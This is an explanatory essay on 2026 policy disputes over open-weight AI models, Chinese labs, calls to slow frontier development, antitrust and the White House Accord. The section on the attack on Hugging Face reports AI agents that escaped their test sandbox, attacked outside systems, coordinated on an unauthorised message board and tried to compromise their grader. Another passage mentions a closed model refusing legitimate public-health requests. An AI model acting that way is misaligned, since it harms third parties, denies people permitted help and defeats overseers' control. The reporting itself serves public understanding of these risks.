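The gap also matters to people who want open weights as a check on concentrated power. If progress is steady, a public that is always five months behind can do most of what the leaders can. If AI begins to do most AI research, a five-month gap could mean a large difference in ability. Open weights would then be least effective as a check in the situation that opponents of concentrated power fear most.

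### Defenders, attackers and viruses

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from Zhipu, in its response, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). A defender who investigates an attack has to show a model malicious code, and a closed model's safeguards can block the request as if it came from an attacker. Claude had refused some legitimate requests from American public-health officials the year before. Running an open model on the defender's own machines avoids such refusals and keeps evidence of the break-in away from outside companies.

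An opposite example comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks in late September and early October. The House committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Both episodes are single cases, and the offence-defence balance in software remains about as uncertain as it was before them.

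Amodei's argument about biology is stronger. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials. Defence would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried the COVID-19 vaccines into production. A defender with the same model would learn what to build but would still have to test, manufacture and administer a vaccine. The letter discusses defence almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity and does not answer this argument.

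Nobody has shown that current models can guide a novice through every step of making such a weapon, and Amodei himself says that tests should settle the question. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. Their research suggests a partial compromise, in which a developer could publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but knows very little virology. Most businesses would not notice the loss, but medical researchers would, and they might need supervised access to a fuller version.

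### Who gains from free models

The signatories have commercial reasons to support open-weight models. Economists call products that people use together, such as printers and ink, complements, and a seller of one profits when the other becomes cheaper. Suppose a bank has $1 million for AI and pays a closed laboratory $700,000 to use its model. If a free model does the job, the bank can spend more of that money on chips, cloud computing and software. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing, and all five signed the letter. Nvidia also has a reason to want many buyers, because a few enormous laboratories would have more power over its prices.

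For start-ups, a model is just an expense. DoorDash, the delivery company, signed the letter and uses several families of Chinese models. SpaceX also signed while it was buying the company that had built Cursor's model on Kimi.

OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, although their signatures look more surprising because their AI businesses rely mainly on closed models. OpenAI already publishes smaller models while keeping its best ones closed, and the letter does not call for either company to do more than that. Their signing also left Anthropic to face the criticism alone.

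Anthropic's position also serves its interests, since a crackdown on distillation would protect its most valuable product from imitators. Critics quoted by Axios consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic most directly. Krikorian considers it significant that the loudest warnings came when models were becoming cheap, but he writes in the same article that Amodei warned Congress about open-source AI in 2023. Those dates do not fit the charge that Amodei invented a danger to protect his revenue.

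### Meta's changes of policy

Meta is an example of how much a company's principles can depend on its market. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside the largest Llama 3.1 model. He explained that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away did not hurt its income. He also wanted Meta never again to depend on a competitor's platform as it had on Apple's, and he argued that openness would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. On misuse, he expected large institutions with plenty of computing power to hold small bad actors in check. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance to people who fear the large institutions themselves.

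Meta's openness had limits even then. Özcan and colleagues write that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but that Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. They also criticise Meta for publishing its Llama 4 models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. By July it was among the first to sign the letter in favour of open weights. In August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, while Zuckerberg argued in an op-ed that the United States should lower its barriers to open models.

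Each step has a reasonable explanation. A company may think one model is safe to publish and another is not, and it may want to earn back the cost of the stronger one. But outsiders had no say in any of these decisions. Bostrom had warned that a laboratory has made no credible commitment to share advanced AI if it can reverse its openness. A university that planned its research around Llama would have learned in April that such openness can be reversed.

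### Relying on Chinese laboratories

If American companies publish only what suits them, step 4 of the opponents' argument depends largely on Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The House committee believes that China gives its models away as a strategy, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommend "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and receive help from state funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

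These claims come from politicians who want to reduce the use of Chinese AI, but the basic worry holds even if there is no plot. A company that loses money on free models will stop giving them away when its investors lose patience. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong at a reported valuation of about $50 billion, and its new shareholders would expect a profit.

Washington can also cut the supply. In November, it tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The investor Bob Chen said these rules and the measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Alibaba said it was training its next models on its own chips, so the effect may fade. Anthropic had already made its models harder to copy. *Washington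 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped users from altering the record of a conversation, a trick for extracting the model's reasoning.

If the distillation allegations are even partly true, the best open models depend on closed ones. Moonshot's customers would then be benefiting in part from Anthropic's spending when they use Kimi K3, and open models could fall further behind if a closed laboratory learned to prevent copying.

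Published weights remain available despite all of this, but a copy from 2026 will be a poor check on whoever controls the best model of 2029. The public needs a steady supply of new open models to keep that check effective, and nobody had promised such a supply by the end of 2026.

A government could pay for open-weight models. The House committee recommends a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This resembles Andy Konwinski's research commons, and Uren thinks building an American alternative is the best idea in the committee's report. Libertarians would have to accept government funding for models they see as a safeguard against the state.

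### The position in December 2026

The administration had not banned Chinese open-weight models by the end of November, and its policy roughly matched a prediction reported in July. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had relayed one Axios source's prediction that the real policy would be "slower and more durable" than a ban and would work through procurement rules and public pressure.

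On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the report of their seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Under the main restrictions among their 12 recommendations, listed in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, federal agencies and their contractors would stop using Chinese models for government work, and operators of critical infrastructure would remove them from sensitive functions. An order made public in October had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

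Rules like these restrict government purchases but leave private citizens free to download what they like, so libertarians can accept them more easily than a general ban. Some of the evidence for them is weak. Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about risk because it warns of dangers that ordinary tests might miss, and any AI system could have such dangers. He adds that DoorDash already treated its models' outputs as untrusted and checked the files before using them.

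The Treasury and the White House had also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report, describes the aim as discouraging such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran its few Chinese ones through American providers. A disclosure rule would be hard to apply, because developers adapt and rename open models, and a company may not know where its supplier's model came from. Pressure was having an effect even without a rule, as Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

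Several bills were pending. In September The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on a proposal to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes three efforts aimed at chips:

- A proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China.
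- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for using controlled chips from a distance.

These bills would restrict the chips used to train open models but not the weights already published, which comes close to Amodei's first recommendation. Congress had only until early January to pass them. Any bill not passed by then would lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

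## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI development

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open-weights letter appeared, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter. They were concerned mainly with whether anyone could slow down the companies building the strongest models, and less with who could download a model. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a way to slow these companies down, and several critics called his plan a cartel.

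### What the employees and Amodei asked for

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask anyone to pause yet. A copy of the list from the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

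The signatories worried that competition was pushing every company to go faster while AI did more and more of the research. Willison notes that Anthropic already produced 80 per cent of its code with its own model. Writing code is only part of research, but if AI took over the rest, developers could build each generation of models before anyone had properly tested the last.

Zvi Mowshowitz supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that governments and companies that do not prepare will either fail to coordinate or do it by "much worse mechanisms". The June order against Fable, which officials improvised in private, is a fair example of what he meant.

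Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal analysis, sets out his three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, and report incidents as they happened.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass further safety tests before anyone developed it further. Companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
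3. Governments, including authoritarian ones, would agree on limits and allow international inspections.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas invited evaluators can see only what the company agrees to show them, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

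### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei gave AI's part in AI research and the July attack on Hugging Face as his two reasons for acting now. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that graded them.

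METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, put the number of attackers at about 700 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the grading worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks.

The attack is good evidence for placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not determine until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. An evaluator with access to the test might have noticed sooner.

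The attack is weaker evidence that the whole industry should slow down, because a more secure test environment might have prevented it without delaying any model. Amodei could answer that companies neglect such precautions because they are racing. That is plausible, but one incident is not enough to show it.

### Too powerful to distribute or to centralise

The dispute over Amodei's motives had begun a month before his essay. On the podcast *All-In*, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks noted that Amodei's reply did not address the alleged remark. Baker's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot confirm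 what Amodei said.

Amodei answered the broader charge by writing that the need for computing power naturally concentrates economic power, and that open models only partly prevent this. He said such concentration was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive. He added that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. The revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws partly support him.

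Sacks replied that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize". He called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and vehicles and are notorious for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China went ahead.

The comparison partly weakens his argument, because a DMV licenses almost anyone who passes a simple test and has little power to favour one driver over another. Kahn defends regulation by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants, which face more rules than the AI laboratories do and still number more than 3,000. But a food inspector knows what to look for, and a restaurant is cheap to open. An AI regulator would have to judge a few very valuable models with tests that experts still dispute, so its officials would have far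 more discretion than a DMV clerk.

Vice President JD Vance attacked the international part of the campaign in September. Townhall quotes him accusing the companies of building "Frankenstein" and then asking for "a one-world governance structure for artificial intelligence". He told them to stop building it or give other companies the tools to defend themselves.

Amodei had not proposed a world government, but Vance's worry has some basis, because inspectors who could verify a limit in every country would need considerable powers. His advice to stop is less helpful, because the signatories' complaint was that a company that stops alone loses its place to a competitor. He was right that defenders need access to strong models, but his own administration had taken Fable away from all of them in June.

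Some supporters of regulation were also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objected to letting Anthropic set the pace, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument does not depend on whether Amodei is sincere, and in that respect it resembles Brockman and Sutskever's argument against Musk in 2017.

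### When an agreement to slow down is a cartel

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

Suppose two companies share $30 billion of revenue equally, and each spends $10 billion on racing to build the next model. Each makes a profit of $5 billion. If both slow down and spend only $4 billion, each makes $11 billion. But if only one slows down, its competitor might take $24 billion of the revenue and make a profit of $14 billion, leaving the slower company with a profit of $2 billion. Each company therefore earns more by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer to slow down together.

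In this example, the companies more than double their profits by agreeing to slow down, without counting any concern for safety, while their customers wait longer for better models. An honest safety agreement can therefore look the same from outside as a cartel, and we can infer little about a company's motives from its willingness to sign.

Such agreements may violate American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, including price fixing and plain limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

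A good motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule among engineers not to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected a defence that treated competition itself as the problem.

The law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation:

| What the companies do | Probable legal position |
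|---|---|
| One company slows down or invites evaluators on its own | Section 1 does not apply, because there is no agreement with a competitor |
| Several share technical information about attacks and flaws | Officials said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to be a problem |
| Several fund safety research together, but each sets its own schedule | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
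| Several agree to slow development | Courts might condemn it without weighing the benefits |
| A law requires each of them to slow down | They are obeying the law, not making an agreement |

In his essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

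Companies asking for an antitrust exemption found little sympathy in either party. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law could deal with dangerous products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

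These critics are convincing about shared warnings and joint research, but much less convincing about an agreement on pace, which the 2014 statement does not cover. The companies also have less official guidance than they used to. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, explains that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

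Four customers sued within a week of the essay, alleging in *Buist v. Anthropic* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. That seems a weak basis for the case, because Altman's specific promise was to admit evaluators, which OpenAI could do alone. The talks between the companies could matter more if they covered release dates or computing power.

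### Who could supervise a slowdown

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how developers might respond to a model with dangerous abilities, describes four arrangements:

- Each developer decides whether to pause, under pressure from the public.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
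- The law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

Any one company would find it hard to deceive a single auditor, but the auditor could stop companies whose own models had passed, so its independence would be very important. Sacks has already questioned METR's independence, writing that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but receives some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

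Such ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong. But its report on Hugging Face can't show whether METR is biased toward Anthropic, because the report embarrassed Anthropic's main competitor. The same article claims that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture could lose a lot of money by displeasing Anthropic. It would be better for a public body to assign evaluators than for each company to choose its own.

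In early September, three state legislators, Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. In their letter, posted on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they call the framework an addition to government action, not a replacement. States can protect companies from federal antitrust law only if they adopt a clear policy and actively supervise what the companies do. Because the letter provided neither the policy nor the supervision, companies that accepted the invitation would have taken a legal risk.

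Amodei would prefer a law. He wrote that the most effective way to slow development was "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", since it would bind those that refused to cooperate. This weakens the charge that he wants a private cartel but does not answer the charge of regulatory capture. Whoever enforced the law would also have much of the power that Jeremy Howard feared a licensing board would have.

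### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises instead. On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describe four layers of control:

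1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and has any faults fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports on them.

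The accord would not slow anyone down. Its third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but he wanted evaluators to have permanent access much like an employee's. Kumari notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a stricter version, in which an independent evaluator would publish a review of each frontier developer's tests and risk reports.

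The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Two weeks earlier, Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, had objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". His objection also applies to these standards, although voluntary standards harm a newcomer only if customers or officials begin to demand them.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each board committee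 is to meet to review compliance. These dates come from a White House statement that CNA quotes. They make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under it.

### The criticism from the left

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* rejects both of July's letters. It argues that the signatories of the open-weights letter want to spread AI through the whole economy, while the employees want governments to manage frontier AI with help from the few companies developing it. According to the article, neither group questions whether private companies should own the technology or whether the public may refuse it. Seger and colleagues had already observed that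 open weights give the public little say over AI. Truthout applies the same point to the working conditions of the people who label training data and to the use of AI in surveillance and war.

This fairly describes what the letters leave out and explains how OpenAI could endorse both. But state ownership alone would produce the monopoly that libertarians fear most. Truthout also mentions community and worker governance, which might divide control more widely but would still need a way to keep a dangerous model from being stolen or misused.

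### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics on the right expect a slowdown to preserve the leaders' advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts open models about four months behind the best closed ones and says the gap will close "unless Washington keeps it open". Whether a slowdown would do that depends on how the rule works. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader, and both normally progress at the same speed:

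| Rule | How far behind the follower is afterwards |
|---|---|
| No limit | 4 months |
| Everyone develops at half speed | 8 months |
| Companies slow to half speed only once they reach the leader's present level | 4 months, but the gap in ability is half as large |
| Each company waits six months for approval at that level | 4 months |
| The same, but evaluators can examine only one company at a time | 6 months |
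| Nobody may go beyond that level for six months | Level with the leader |

A general speed limit would thus favour the leader, while a temporary ceiling would let others catch up. Sacks's complaint about queues also matters, because a shortage of evaluators would prolong the leader's advantage even if the evaluators treated every company alike.

The table assumes that a company makes no progress while it waits, but the leader could keep earning money from its existing models, buy more chips, and use its unreleased model for research. A rule that delayed only public releases could therefore increase its lead. A limit on using AI to improve AI would shrink the lead, since the companies with the best models gain most from doing so. Nobody could enforce such a limit without seeing inside the laboratories, so people who fear concentrated power have their own reason to want embedded evaluators.

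Audit costs also matter. Exempting small companies should spare them most of this expense, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds do so. Townhall criticizes Amodei's essay for leaving out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money, but liability has the weakness Dean Ball identified.

If the limits bound only American companies, Chinese developers would be the ones to catch up. People who want open weights as a check on American laboratories might welcome that, as long as the Chinese developers kept publishing their models. Amodei would not, because he wants the United States to stay ahead. Without an agreement with China, he could support a slowdown only while the American lead lasted.
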